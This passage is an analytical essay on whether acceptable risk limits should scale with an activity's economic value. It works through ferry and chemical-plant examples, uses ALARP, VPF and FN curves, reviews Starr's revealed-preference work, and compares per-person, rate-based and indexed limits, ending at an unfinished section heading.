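# Value-indexed risk thresholds: whether and how to tie acceptable risk to an activity's economic value

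## What a risk threshold limits, and where economic value can enter

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the estimated risk (the likelihood and severity of harm) that a regulator or operator will accept from an activity. Many thresholds are fixed numbers. A value-indexed threshold rises or falls with the activity's economic value, so one activity can be acceptable while a less valuable one with the same risk is not. Shipping has the most developed version, and people who set limits for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time) could in principle adopt it.

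Suppose two ferries run the same crossing, one with 300 passengers and the other with 3,000, and a passenger is equally safe on either. On average, ten times as many people will die in a year on the large ferry, because it carries ten times as many. A regulator who wants to cap expected deaths per ship must decide whether the same cap should apply to both.

### Individual risk, societal risk and the FN curve

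Individual risk, the yearly probability that the activity kills one particular exposed person, is the same on both ferries. The ferries differ in societal risk, which is the combined risk of death to everyone the activity affects. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a review of different industries' criteria written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, describes two common ways to measure societal risk. One is potential loss of life (PLL), the expected number of deaths per year. The other is the FN curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people against N.

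Both come out of the same list of accidents. The frequencies below are invented, and much rounder than a real ship's would be.

| Ferry | Accident | Frequency per year | Deaths (N) | Frequency × deaths | F: frequency of N or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 passengers | Fall overboard | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00111 |
| 300 passengers | Fire | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.00011 |
| 300 passengers | Capsize | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
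| 3,000 passengers | Fall overboard | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01011 |
| 3,000 passengers | Fire | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00011 |
| 3,000 passengers | Capsize | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

A fall kills one person on either ship, so the large ferry has ten times as many falls as the small one. Fires and capsizes are equally frequent on both ships and kill the same share of the people aboard.

PLL is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its number of deaths, which gives 0.003 deaths a year for the small ferry and 0.03 for the large one. If the same 300 people made every crossing on the small ferry, each would face an average risk of 0.003 / 300, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The same calculation for the large ferry, 0.03 / 3,000, gives the same risk. If 3,000 people instead took turns on the small ferry, each making a tenth of the crossings, individual risk would drop to 1 in a million a year,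 but PLL would stay the same. This is why transport tends to combine low individual risks with fairly high societal ones, as Spouge and Skjong point out, and why a limit on individual risk can't replace a limit on total deaths.

On an FN curve, F is the combined frequency of all accidents that kill at least N people. On the small ferry only a capsize kills 100 or more, so F at N = 100 is 0.00001. Fires and capsizes both kill at least 10, so F at N = 10 is 0.00011, and all three accidents count at N = 1. Both axes are logarithmic because the numbers span several powers of ten, and F stays level between one accident size and the next. Adding up F at every whole number of deaths from 1 upwards gives the PLL, which is 0.003 for the small ferry and 0.03 for the large one. Unlike PLL, the curve also shows how the risk is split between frequent small accidents and rare large ones.

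A regulator can limit societal risk with a single number for PLL or with a line on the FN graph that the curve must stay below. The slope of the line matters as much as its height. For the transport of dangerous goods in Britain, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances (ACDS) set the line at 0.1/N, so an accident with ten times the deaths had to be ten times rarer. Under the Dutch line for industrial sites, 0.001/N², it has to be a hundred times rarer. The steeper line expresses an aversion to catastrophes beyond the number of deaths they cause. It is less clear than regulators have often assumed that the public shares this aversion. Spouge and Skjong cite surveys in which people gave no extra weight to rare multiple-death accidents once the researchers had separated out lack of control and blame.

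The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses a single point as its limit where others use a line. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people, which is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE meant this limit for major industrial sites and warned against applying it to very different risks, so testing ferries against it is only an exercise. The small ferry would have such an accident once in 100,000 years and the large one about once in 9,100. Both are within the limit, but the small ferry is at 5% of it and the large one at 55%, even though a passenger has no safety reason to prefer either.

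Under a PLL cap of 0.01 deaths a year, the small ferry would pass and the large one would fail. Ten small ferries would each pass, even though together they would match the large ferry's 3,000 passengers and 0.03 expected deaths a year.

### The three regions and the value of preventing a fatality

Regulators rarely draw a single line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. The framework HSE still relies on, which dates from 1988, has two lines. A risk above the upper line is intolerable. A risk below the lower line is negligible, or "broadly acceptable" in HSE's wording, and the regulator will not usually ask for further reductions. In the ALARP region between the two lines, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until further measures would cost too much for the harm they would prevent.

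HSE sets the upper limit for individual risk at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and the lower limit at 1 in a million for both. It calls these guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 a construction worker's risk of death was about 1 in 21,000. That risk and the ferries' 1 in 100,000 are both well inside the ALARP region between the limits, where most of the argument over the safety of such activities takes place.

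That argument requires a value of preventing a fatality (VPF), the sum a decision-maker will spend to avoid one statistical death. The VPF is easily mistaken for the worth of somebody's life. HSE's 2001 figure of about £1 million meant that an average person would pay about £10 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. A hundred thousand such people would together pay £1 million and could expect one fewer death among them.

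Suppose the large ferry's owner could fit a fire-suppression system that halves the frequency of fatal fires and costs $600,000 over a 25-year life. Fires account for 0.01 expected deaths a year, so the system would avert 0.005 a year, or 0.125 over 25 years. That works out to $4.8 million per death averted, leaving out discounting, injuries and damage to the ship. The system is worth fitting if this figure is below the VPF. It is too expensive under the $3 million VPF in shipping's guidelines, which was based on 1998 data, but worth fitting under Spouge and Skjong's recalculated VPF of about $7 million. They also suggest testing decisions across a range from $4 million to $8 million, and the system would not be worth fitting at the bottom of that range.

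On the small ferry, even a cheaper system at $200,000 would avert only 0.0125 deaths, a cost of $16 million per death averted. The ALARP duty can therefore require more of the large ship than of the small one even when their passengers face identical risks, because each device on the large ship protects more people.

British law also weights the comparison in favour of safety. In a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road, the Court of Appeal held that a precaution is reasonably practicable unless there is a "gross disproportion" between its cost and the risk it removes. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives an example, in 2003 prices, of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing that risk entirely is worth £9,283.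 HSE then multiplies this by up to about ten to allow for disproportion, which brings the reasonable spend to around £93,000. The expected number of deaths from the explosion over the 25 years is only 0.005, so £93,000 is £18.6 million per death averted, about fourteen times the VPF that HSE started from. Part of that gap arises because the £93,000 also covers injuries.

The value of preventing a fatality (VPF) varies a good deal between countries. In 2012 dollars, Spouge and Skjong found VPFs of $2.8 million for British roads, $4.5 million for Norwegian ones and $9.1 million for American ones. They attribute the differences to national income and method. British officials ask people what they would pay for safety, while American officials infer it from behaviour, such as how much extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs. The VPF doesn't depend on the earnings of the particular activity,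 so a ferry line that doubles its profits faces the same VPF as before.

### Justification, optimisation and the upper limit

People accept a risk only as part of a decision that also brings some compensating benefit, as Vatn argues in *A discussion of the acceptable risk problem*, following Fischhoff and colleagues. Benefits can affect whether an activity should be allowed at all, how much to spend on making it safer, and where the upper limit on its risk lies. Someone can consistently count benefits in one of these decisions and not in another.

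Radiation safety separates the questions unusually well. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (ICRP, 2007) restates the commission's three principles: justification, optimisation and dose limits. Under justification, any decision that changes people's exposure "should do more good than harm", in the wording quoted on ICRPaedia, the commission's reference site. Optimisation, which is closely related to ALARP, requires keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, "taking into account economic and societal factors".

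Suppose a firm wants to X-ray the welds on a new pipeline. The first step, justification, is to decide whether finding bad welds does enough good to offset the radiation dose to the crew. If it does, the next step, optimisation, is to decide how thick the shielding should be, how far back the crew should stand, and whether a faster film is worth its price. The dose limits then apply to each worker and are the same however valuable the pipeline is.

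Justification weighs an activity's total benefit against its total harm, though rarely by calculation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes that the decision goes beyond radiation protection to economic, societal and environmental matters, and that people differ over what counts as good and harm. Even when expressed in numbers, justification is a weak constraint. If the large ferry brought a net benefit of $21 million a year before counting deaths, then at a VPF of $7 million the benefit would outweigh the harm at anything up to three deaths a year. That is a hundred times the ferry's actual PLL, so a very unsafe ferry could pass the test.

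Optimisation considers the benefit of the safety measure rather than that of the activity, so the ferry's revenue did not appear in the fire-suppression example. Revenue can still affect the result, because HSE lets an operator count continuing production losses as part of a measure's cost. If the precaution were a lower speed that meant fewer crossings, the cost would include the lost earnings. The more each crossing earns, the more expensive that precaution becomes per death averted, and the easier it is to argue that it isn't reasonably practicable. An activity's value can therefore loosen the safety demands on it even where no risk threshold is indexed to that value.

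Benefits play almost no part in HSE's upper limit on risk. A risk above this limit is "unacceptable whatever the level of benefits", barring exceptional reasons. HSE describes this as an equity criterion, which starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. The operator may weigh costs against benefits for risks below the limit, but may not use them to move the limit or justify a risk above it.

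In its simplest form, a value-indexed threshold sets the limit on PLL at q × V, where V is the activity's yearly economic value and q, the benchmark rate, is the number of deaths per unit of economic value in some comparison industry. With an invented q of 0.5 deaths per billion dollars, a small ferry worth $10 million a year would have a limit of 0.005 deaths a year, and a large one worth $100 million would have a limit of 0.05. Both ferries now pass by the same margin. The operator still has to justify the service and reduce its risks as far below the limit as is reasonably practicable.

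The limit that varies with economic value is usually the one on societal risk. Shipping, for instance, indexes its societal limits but keeps its limits on individual risk fixed. *Risk Acceptance and Cost Benefit Criteria Applied in the Maritime Industry* (Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen, 2015) lists these individual limits as 1 in 1,000 a year for crew and 1 in 10,000 a year for passengers.

The distinction between limiting an activity's risk and deciding whether the activity is justified isn't always sharp. In 1991 ACDS added a line to its FN graph for British ports that handle dangerous goods, and scaled it to the tonnage shipped as a rough proxy for the value of the trade. Risks above the line were "possibly unjustifiable", and the regulator was to reassess the risks and benefits of the trade as a whole, but the port had not broken a limit.

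"Indexed" also doesn't specify whether the permitted total rises or falls with value. Under q × V, the total grows in proportion to value, so permitted deaths per dollar stay constant. A regulator could instead let the total grow more slowly than value, or make it shrink, perhaps reasoning that an operator who earns more can pay for more protection. Two European transport regulators have made different choices of this kind, though for traffic rather than money. Spouge and Skjong explain that European railways measure safety by accident rates, so total deaths may rise as traffic grows. EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, aims to stop the number of accidents caused by air traffic management from rising at all, so if flights double, the permitted risk per flight has to halve.

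## Deciding whether the limit should move with value

A regulator can let the limit on an activity's total expected deaths rise with its economic value, keep the limit fixed, or lower it as the value grows. The case for letting it rise starts with people's willingness to accept risks for the sake of benefits. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) gives the example of drivers who pass a slow car, knowing the danger, if the time saved seems worth it. The US Environmental Protection Agency came to a similar view after reading a court case over vinyl chloride as requiring it to determine an acceptable risk. It surveyed existing standards, found no fixed level acceptable in every case, and listed an activity's advantages among the factors that can affect whether a risk is acceptable.

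The justification principle already counts an activity's benefits. Someone who wants an indexed limit therefore has to explain why benefits should also change the limit, and why the limit should change in proportion to them.

### Large units, small units and splitting

One reason to let the limit move with value is that a fixed limit fits only one size of unit. In *Societal risk and societal benefits*, Skjong and Eknes (2002) proposed limits that take account of an activity's importance to society. Under those limits, the acceptable FN lines for their example ships differed by one to two orders of magnitude. Spouge and Skjong, in a review published by the classification society DNV GL (2015), warn that a line drawn for a 1,000-passenger ship can mislead for much larger or smaller ones. By their figures, that line would be 3.6 times too strict for a cruise ship with 4,622 passengers and about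 three times too lenient for one with 270.

These figures won't persuade someone who thinks that a ship with 4,622 people aboard should meet a stricter standard per passenger, but the splitting argument doesn't depend on whether that view is right. Under the earlier cap of 0.01 expected deaths a year, the large ferry failed with 0.03, while ten small ferries with the same total each passed. Suppose the small ferries are 50% more dangerous per passenger, perhaps because ten ships in a busy strait have more chances to collide. Each would have 0.0045 expected deaths a year and would still pass. The owner could then comply with the limit by replacing the large ferry with ten small ones, even though this would raise total expected deaths from 0.03 to 0.045 a year.

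The same problem affects any limit that grows more slowly than value. Let the limit be c × V^a, where V is the unit's value and c and a are constants the regulator picks. Splitting one unit into n equal parts multiplies the total allowance by n^(1−a). A fixed cap has a = 0, so splitting ten ways gives the owner ten times the allowance. With a = 0.5, the same split gives about three times the allowance. If a is above 1, owners gain by merging instead, and at a = 2 two equal firms could double their combined allowance by merging. Splitting or merging leaves the total allowance unchanged only when a = 1, which makes the limit proportional to value.

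A regulator could answer the splitting argument by applying the cap to the whole route or fleet. One owner would then gain nothing by splitting a ship, but the regulator would still have to account for size when comparing a big fleet with a small one. A better answer is that the argument supports scaling the cap in proportion to size, but not measuring size in money. Passengers, tonnes or crossings would work as well as dollars, because each adds up when units combine. Money is needed mainly for comparing activities that share no physical unit, such as a ferry and a refinery.

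Proportional scaling also permits the more dangerous fleet. At the earlier invented rate of 0.5 deaths per billion dollars, each small ferry has a limit of 0.005 deaths and passes because its risk is 0.0045. Splitting no longer increases the owner's total allowance, but the ALARP duty is still needed to make the owner prefer the safer ship.

### Starr's cube law

If accepted risk does rise with benefit, the next question is how fast. The American engineer Chauncey Starr offered an answer in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had reached acceptable balances between benefits and deaths "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps", so old accident statistics would reveal those balances. He also had to assume that these preferences last long enough to guide later decisions.

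Starr's best-known result was that acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit can have about eight times the risk. He compared miners' accident rates with their hourly wages, and the risks of several voluntary and involuntary activities with an estimate of what each was worth per person. He also inferred that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

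Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reran the analysis on the same data and got different exponents.

| Data | Starr's exponent | Otway and Cohen's exponent | Increase in risk if benefit doubles, on Otway and Cohen's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining wages | about 3 | about 1, after subtracting basic pay | 2 times |
| Voluntary activities | about 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | about 3 | about 6 | 64 times |

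The mining result changed because Starr had treated a miner's whole wage as payment for danger, although miners would earn something even in a perfectly safe mine. Otway and Cohen put that basic pay at about $2.00 an hour in 1967. Suppose one mine pays $2.70 an hour and another, twice as dangerous, pays $3.40. Subtracting basic pay leaves $0.70 as payment for danger in the first and $1.40 in the second, so the payment doubles when the risk doubles, which is a linear relation. But the total wage rises by only 26%, and 1.26 cubed is about 2, so risk appears to rise with the cube of the wage when basic pay is included.

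Even the linear relation is doubtful. Larger coal mines generally paid more than small ones and had fewer accidents, so something other than danger was affecting wages. Otway and Cohen cite a 1971 analysis that added other mining industries and more American states, and concluded that the data didn't justify a third-power relation or any other.

The evidence on involuntary activities is even thinner. Starr's curve had four points, but he had no benefit figure for natural hazards and placed that point arbitrarily, so the sixth-power fit uses only the other three: cars, commercial aviation and electric power. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national output would fall without it. Otway and Cohen show that another reasonable method, based on the output of the utilities, gives about $100. Under a cube law, that tenfold difference in benefit becomes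 a thousandfold difference in accepted risk. Otway and Cohen didn't trust their own curves either, and fitted them only to test Starr's. They concluded that perceived benefits and costs are related in some way, but that a simple formula is unlikely. Starr gave his own caveats, which many people who cited him left out.

Even if Starr's cube law had been sound, it would have been the wrong evidence for a limit on total deaths, because Starr measured benefit per person. If a ferry earns ten times as much because it carries ten times as many passengers, each passenger gains no more than before, so the law gives them no reason to accept more risk. The law could support a looser limit on individual risk where each person gains more, but shipping keeps that limit fixed.

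The premise about trial and error also requires accidents to be frequent enough for society to learn from and small enough for it to recover from. When DNV GL chose a benchmark for passenger ships, it avoided using passenger-ship accident data because an occasional very large accident makes the long-term average hard to establish. If a technology has never had its worst accident, its record can't show what balance people would accept.

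### What people say when asked

In 1978 Fischhoff and four colleagues asked people directly. They recruited 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters, including members' husbands. Some scored 30 activities and technologies for their benefits to society, and others scored them for their risk of death. Everyone then judged whether each activity could be riskier, was acceptable as it stood, or had to be safer, and if so, how many times safer. The researchers divided the perceived risk by this factor to get an acceptable risk.

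Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, report that acceptable risk in the 1978 survey rose only weakly with perceived benefit. The correlation was 0.42 among people who had scored risks and 0.31 among those who had scored benefits, so benefit accounted for about 18% and 10% of the variation. When they repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans, the correlations were −0.19 and −0.12, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

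Some individual answers are hard to reconcile with any rule that allows more risk for greater benefit. Smoking got the lowest benefit score of the 30 items but the second-highest acceptable risk, behind handguns. Police work ranked among the most beneficial, yet on average participants wanted it to be at least twelve times safer. The method explains part of this. If a participant considers the present risk acceptable, the calculation records that risk as the acceptable level, however high it is. Two-thirds of judgments in 2013 rated the present risk acceptable, compared with 40% in 1978. People may also tolerate smoking because smokers choose it, even if they don't think it benefits society much.

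The two samples differ too much for the second survey to refute the first, but together they give little support to an indexed limit. In 1978, qualities such as dread and unfamiliarity helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. Later studies linked dread to an unequal distribution of risks and benefits, which a figure for total value leaves out.

### Who bears the risk and whose value counts

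Two chemical plants on the edges of similar towns might each put 1,000 neighbours at risk, with 0.02 expected deaths a year. One sells $50 million of fertiliser a year and the other sells $500 million of perfume. If the limit is 0.5 deaths per billion dollars of sales, the fertiliser plant is allowed 0.025 expected deaths a year and the perfume plant 0.25. The perfume plant could become more than twelve times as dangerous before it reached its limit, although its neighbours may never buy the perfume.

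Fischhoff objects to comparing total benefits with total risks. Such analyses often rely on the idea that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but nothing obliges the winners to pay. The losers may suspect, with some reason, that they will lose again next time. He proposes that a technology's risk is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society.

Meeting that test might cost the perfume plant very little. Each neighbour faces a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000, which is valued at $140 using a VPF of $7 million. Paying all 1,000 neighbours that amount would cost $140,000 a year, or 0.03% of the plant's revenue. Fischhoff would also accept other forms of compensation, since peace of mind or a reduction in some other risk could compensate people too. But an indexed limit permits the extra risk whether or not the neighbours are compensated.

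A defender of indexing can point out that a fixed limit on individual risk would protect the neighbours even under indexing. If the risk were spread evenly, HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public would cap the perfume plant's risk at 0.1 deaths a year. That is real protection, though the cap is still five times the plant's present risk. Fischhoff also thinks such limits miss the difference between a middle-aged worker who chose cheap housing by the plant gate and a child whose parents couldn't afford to leave when the plant arrived.

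An obvious difficulty with his own test is that one person who loses out could block a technology that helps millions. He therefore accepts some compromise. If a technology fails the test, its proponents would have to offer people better terms or justify an exception, and since nobody can interview everyone, regulators would have to work from the trade-offs that most people would accept. The test still allows some indexing, since it permits more risk in return for more benefit, provided that the same people get both, as ferry passengers largely do.

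Another defect of revenue as a measure of benefit is that what people pay depends on what they have. A poor farmer may need fertiliser far more than a rich customer needs perfume, but the customer can add more to revenue and so to the permitted number of deaths. In a general reply to ethical complaints about such methods, *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025) blames people who use economics in biased ways rather than economics itself. That reply is less convincing for a limit based on revenue, because the bias comes from the choice of revenue as the measure and even an impartial analyst would reproduce it.

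The regulator could instead give more weight to money spent by poorer customers, or count physical output. DNV GL partly counts physical output by multiplying the number of passengers by an average revenue per passenger, so a luxury cruise passenger adds no more to the limit than a ferry passenger. It chose this method because revenue data are scarce and fluctuate with the market, but the effect is also fairer.

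### Acceptance and consent

Starr's method treats putting up with a risk as evidence of accepting it. Miners took dangerous jobs for higher wages, so on this view they agreed to the exchange. A paper from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, disputes this inference. It argues that employees can't secure safe conditions by bargaining, because employers have more power and employees often lack information about hazards. Where a town has only one employer, for example, a miner may take the wage without having a real choice about the danger.

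The Cato Institute's *Safety at Any Price* replies that workers in a fully functioning market receive enough extra pay to make them willing to bear the risk. It also accepts that regulators should step in where misinformation prevents people from making good trade-offs. Both sides therefore agree that a wage is poor evidence of consent if the worker didn't know the risk, but they disagree about how many workers are well enough informed. The case for consent is weaker for the plant's neighbours than for any miner, since they signed no contract and receive no wage. Starr himself noted that authorities or dogma can shape the public's acceptance of involuntary risks.

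The engineer Michael Faber takes the objection much further. In *Formal Criteria Derived from Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Faber (2023) argues that basic values forbid us from consciously taking the life of an unknown member of a group, just as they forbid killing a named person, and concludes that the whole discussion of acceptable risk to life is "meaningless". He instead asks how much society should spend on saving lives, so his conclusion does not prohibit every activity that imposes a risk of death, such as running a ferry. His answer still depends on observed preferences, because he infers how nations trade money against life expectancy, but it does not assume that particular people agreed to a particular danger.

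### Whether profitable activities should be safer

Some people have the opposite intuition and would ask more of the perfume plant because it can afford more. Suppose either plant could fit gas detectors for $50,000 a year and halve its expected deaths from 0.02 to 0.01. A containment building would halve them again, to 0.005, for another $400,000 a year. The building costs $80 million per death averted, which is more than eleven times a VPF of $7 million. But $400,000 is only 0.08% of the perfume plant's revenue, and its neighbours might reasonably ask why the company won't spend it.

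That complaint supports a stricter limit only if operators owe people more protection than a comparison of costs and benefits would require, and if the amount they owe depends on their means. The legal scholar Gregory Keating addresses the first premise in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003), where he describes a clash between economics and ordinary moral sensibility and holds that this sensibility needs a moral theory to support it. The "gross disproportion" test in British law already requires precautions somewhat beyond the point where costs equal benefits, but it applies equally to rich and poor operators.

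The second premise is harder to defend. Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford, since a plant with $500 million of sales may spend nearly all of it on ingredients. Using profit would fix that, but the fertiliser plant's neighbours would then get less protection, through no fault of their own, because the company next door is poor. The looser limit is unfair in the same way, but to the other town. A regulator who wants to use the perfume company's spare money for safety could tax the company and spend the proceeds wherever they would prevent the most deaths.

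### Total benefit and marginal cost

Economists have a more basic objection, which applies to both looser and stricter limits. Regulators already weigh an activity's total benefit when they decide whether it is justified, and the cost of each further safety measure when they apply the ALARP duty. It is unclear what a limit tied to total value would add to these two decisions.

The two plants show the problem. The detectors cost $5 million per death averted at either plant, which is below the VPF of $7 million, so both plants should fit them. The containment building costs $80 million per death averted at either plant, which is too much even if the regulator accepts costs of up to ten times the benefit. Both plants should therefore end up at 0.01 expected deaths a year, regardless of their revenues.

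Faber sets out the same logic for structures. The required spending depends on society's willingness to pay for safety, the number of people exposed, their chance of dying if the structure fails, and how much the safety measure cuts the failure rate, but not on the structure's earnings. The target probability of failure that he cites from the international standard ISO 2394 is about 1 in 1,000 where saving lives is expensive and about 1 in 100,000 where it is cheap.

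Adding an indexed limit to the two plants either has no effect or forces the wrong plant to act. At 0.5 deaths per billion dollars, both plants are within their limits without any new safety equipment. At a stricter rate of 0.1, the fertiliser plant's limit is 0.005 deaths a year and the perfume plant's is 0.05. The fertiliser plant must then build the containment building or close, while the perfume plant complies without fitting the detectors. The building's cost of $400,000 a year would pay for detectors at eight similar plants and avert sixteen times as many deaths. Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue more generally in *Risk Within Reason* that society will keep paying too much for too little health until it corrects such imbalances in cost-effectiveness.

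Closing the fertiliser plant could be even worse. If the plant brings a net benefit of $5 million a year before counting deaths, and its remaining risk is valued at $70,000 a year using the VPF, closing it would give up $5 million a year to avoid a $70,000 loss.

Justification can be written as an indexed limit that allows expected deaths up to the activity's net benefit divided by the VPF. With a VPF of $7 million, the limit is about 143 deaths per billion dollars of net benefit. The invented rate of 0.5 deaths per billion dollars of revenue is far stricter unless the activity's net benefit is only a small fraction of its revenue. Defenders of the invented rate therefore need a reason for setting it so low beyond the requirement that an activity be worth its risks.

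The exception is a precaution that reduces output, like the ferry's slower crossings. Closing for an extra week of inspections would cost the fertiliser plant up to about $1 million in sales and the perfume plant up to about $10 million. If the inspections prevented the same number of deaths at each plant, the regulator could reasonably require them only at the fertiliser plant. This difference would disappear if engineers found a way to inspect without stopping production.

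The redundancy argument holds for an ideal regulator who knows every available measure, its cost and its effect, but real regulators know much less. An operator can pass every marginal test because nobody has thought of the right measure, or because the operator has not disclosed it. Langdalen, in *Contributions to risk management*, observes that analysts usually apply ALARP to single measures in isolation, although one measure can offset another. He also argues that expected-value calculations give too little weight to caution when uncertainty is high.

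A limit on total risk can help reveal safety improvements that the marginal analysis missed. If a plant's expected deaths are far higher relative to its value than those of other industries, some cheap improvements may remain. DNV GL describes its criteria similarly. A ship whose FN curve is in the intolerable region probably still has cost-effective measures available, and the part of the curve that exceeds the limit suggests which accidents to examine first. The indexed limit therefore adds a prompt to investigate, which the other two decisions don't provide, but this is a weaker role than deciding what may operate.

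### When indexing is defensible

The passenger ferry is close to the best case for a limit that moves with value. Most of the people at risk are customers who receive the benefit, and the ship earns more mainly by carrying more of them. The case weakens as value per exposed person rises, and it fails once the indexed limit allows more average individual risk than a fixed individual limit r. An indexed limit of q × V, shared among n exposed people, allows an average individual risk of q × V / n, so the value per exposed person (V / n) must be no more than r / q. At 0.5 deaths per billion dollars, that maximum is $200,000 a year for members of the public under HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000, and $2 million for workers under its limit of 1 in 1,000.

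The large ferry, with about $33,000 of value per passenger, and the fertiliser plant, with $50,000 per neighbour, are well within the bound, but the perfume plant, with $500,000 per neighbour, isn't. An oil platform that earns $2 billion a year with 100 workers has $20 million of value per worker. Its indexed limit would allow one death a year, or an annual risk of 1 in 100 per worker. Skjong and Eknes acknowledge this as an obvious limitation of their method, and give offshore oil and gas as their example of high value with little labour. They would normally also require an activity to pass separate tests of individual risk, cost-effectiveness and environmental harm.

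If the people at risk aren't the ones who benefit, the regulator should, as well as keeping within that bound, be able to show that those people receive something in return. If it can't, it should leave value out of the limit. The measure of value should track the amount of useful service provided more closely than it tracks the price customers pay. The limit should be proportional to that measure, because otherwise operators will have a reason to split or merge.

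The benchmark rate must also come from an industry whose accident record is a reasonable proxy for the activity's own. Airlines have had many accidents, and regulators and manufacturers have fixed many problems after each one. Applying the airline rate to an activity that might kill far more people at once assumes that the public would accept the same average number of deaths from rarer, larger accidents, and that someone would be left to learn from the accident and compensate the victims.

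Finally, the duty to reduce risk has to continue below the limit. Otherwise the perfume plant could leave out the gas detectors, save $50,000 a year, and still comply.

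## Choosing between an indexed limit and the alternatives regulators use

Regulators rarely tie a risk limit to an activity's value. When Spouge and Skjong reviewed criteria in transport, energy, chemicals and healthcare, they found only one method outside shipping that took account of value in a societal limit, a method for British ports that handle dangerous cargo. Other regulators limit the risk per person, per flight-hour or per kilometre, or cap the total risk. Two such limits can be equally strict today but differ widely once the activity has doubled in size, so a good way to compare them is to work out how strict each would be after a doubling.

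The large ferry described earlier has 3,000 passengers, 0.03 expected deaths a year and an individual risk of 1 in 100,000. Its owner could double the business by buying an identical ship and filling it with 3,000 new passengers. Expected deaths would rise to 0.06 a year, and individual risk would stay the same. If the original 3,000 people instead made twice as many trips, expected deaths would also rise to 0.06 a year, but each passenger's risk would double to 1 in 50,000.

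### A limit per person

The second ship brings the owner no closer to HSE's limits of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, because its passengers are as safe as those on the first. The same would be true of a hundred more ships. Only more frequent travel would raise a passenger's annual risk towards the limit, and the original passengers could make ten times as many crossings before they reached 1 in 10,000.

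The limits grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 the inquiry's inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. His reason, as quoted by HSE, was that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. The workers' limit reflects the highest risks that substantial groups of workers, such as fishing crews, already faced, and the public's limit is ten times lower. Neither limit depends on how many people face the risk.

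An activity can therefore meet a per-person limit and still kill many people. Between 1994 and 1999, by HSE's figures, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year. That is below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, but in a population of some 57 million it means about 38 deaths a year. HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who avoided the cost of simple safety checks.

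British airports show how a limit per person can make growth expensive. Where the yearly risk that a plane will crash on a particular spot and kill someone there exceeds 1 in 10,000, the government expects the airport to offer to buy the homes and workplaces. If nothing else changes, doubling the number of flights doubles the risk everywhere, so a house at 1 in 20,000 reaches the limit. The airport can still expand if it offers to buy out the people most exposed. According to Spouge and Skjong, the policy's designers set the limit by asking people who lived near airports how much they would want to be paid to accept various risks. They classed a risk as intolerable if that amount exceeded the cost of relocation. They considered adding an FN line but rejected it.

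### A rate per unit of activity

Aviation's best-known target is a rate. Under the European rules for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure, meaning one that causes multiple deaths, must happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. The figure comes from old accident records, in which aircraft had a serious accident about once in a million flight-hours and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators then divided that tenth equally, and rather arbitrarily, among about 100 possible failure conditions.

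The target therefore applies to one failure condition at a time, such as the loss of a particular control system. If a fleet flies 50 million hours a year and each of 100 conditions is exactly at the limit, the fleet can expect five catastrophic failures a year. At 100 million hours, the same limit permits an expected ten, although nobody decided that society should accept twice as many crashes. The European rules set no matching target for the whole aircraft, whose safety depends more on human error than on technical failure.

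Railways use rates too. In 1999 the British rail industry set a target of fewer than 0.19 accidental deaths per million train-kilometres. A network that ran 500 million train-kilometres a year would meet the target with fewer than 95 deaths, and one that ran twice as many would meet it with fewer than 190. The European Union later gave each member state reference values based on that state's accident record from 2004 to 2009, with a serious injury counting as a tenth of a death.

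A rate of this kind already indexes total risk to volume, though not to money. The regulator still has to choose the unit of volume. If a railway doubles its passengers by filling empty seats, its passenger-kilometres double but its train-kilometres don't. A limit per passenger-kilometre would then allow twice as many deaths, while a limit per train-kilometre would allow the same number as before. The European targets for passengers use both units.

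Indexing to money makes the limit depend on prices. The large ferry earns $100 million a year, so at the earlier invented rate of 0.5 deaths per billion dollars, its limit is 0.05 deaths. Suppose its owner buys the second ship and has to halve fares to fill both. Revenue and the limit stay the same, so the two ships, with 0.06 expected deaths, fail. The line has to become safer or shrink, even though twice as many people get a cheaper crossing. If the owner instead kept one ship and doubled fares without losing any passengers, the limit would rise to 0.1 deaths, even though nobody new would travel. A limit per passenger-crossing avoids both results.

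A rate limit treats every unit of activity as equally worthwhile. An airline that adds pointless flights is allowed the same risk per hour as one that adds useful flights, and neither has to show that the extra flying is worth the extra deaths. The regulator still needs the justification test to decide whether it is.

### A fixed total

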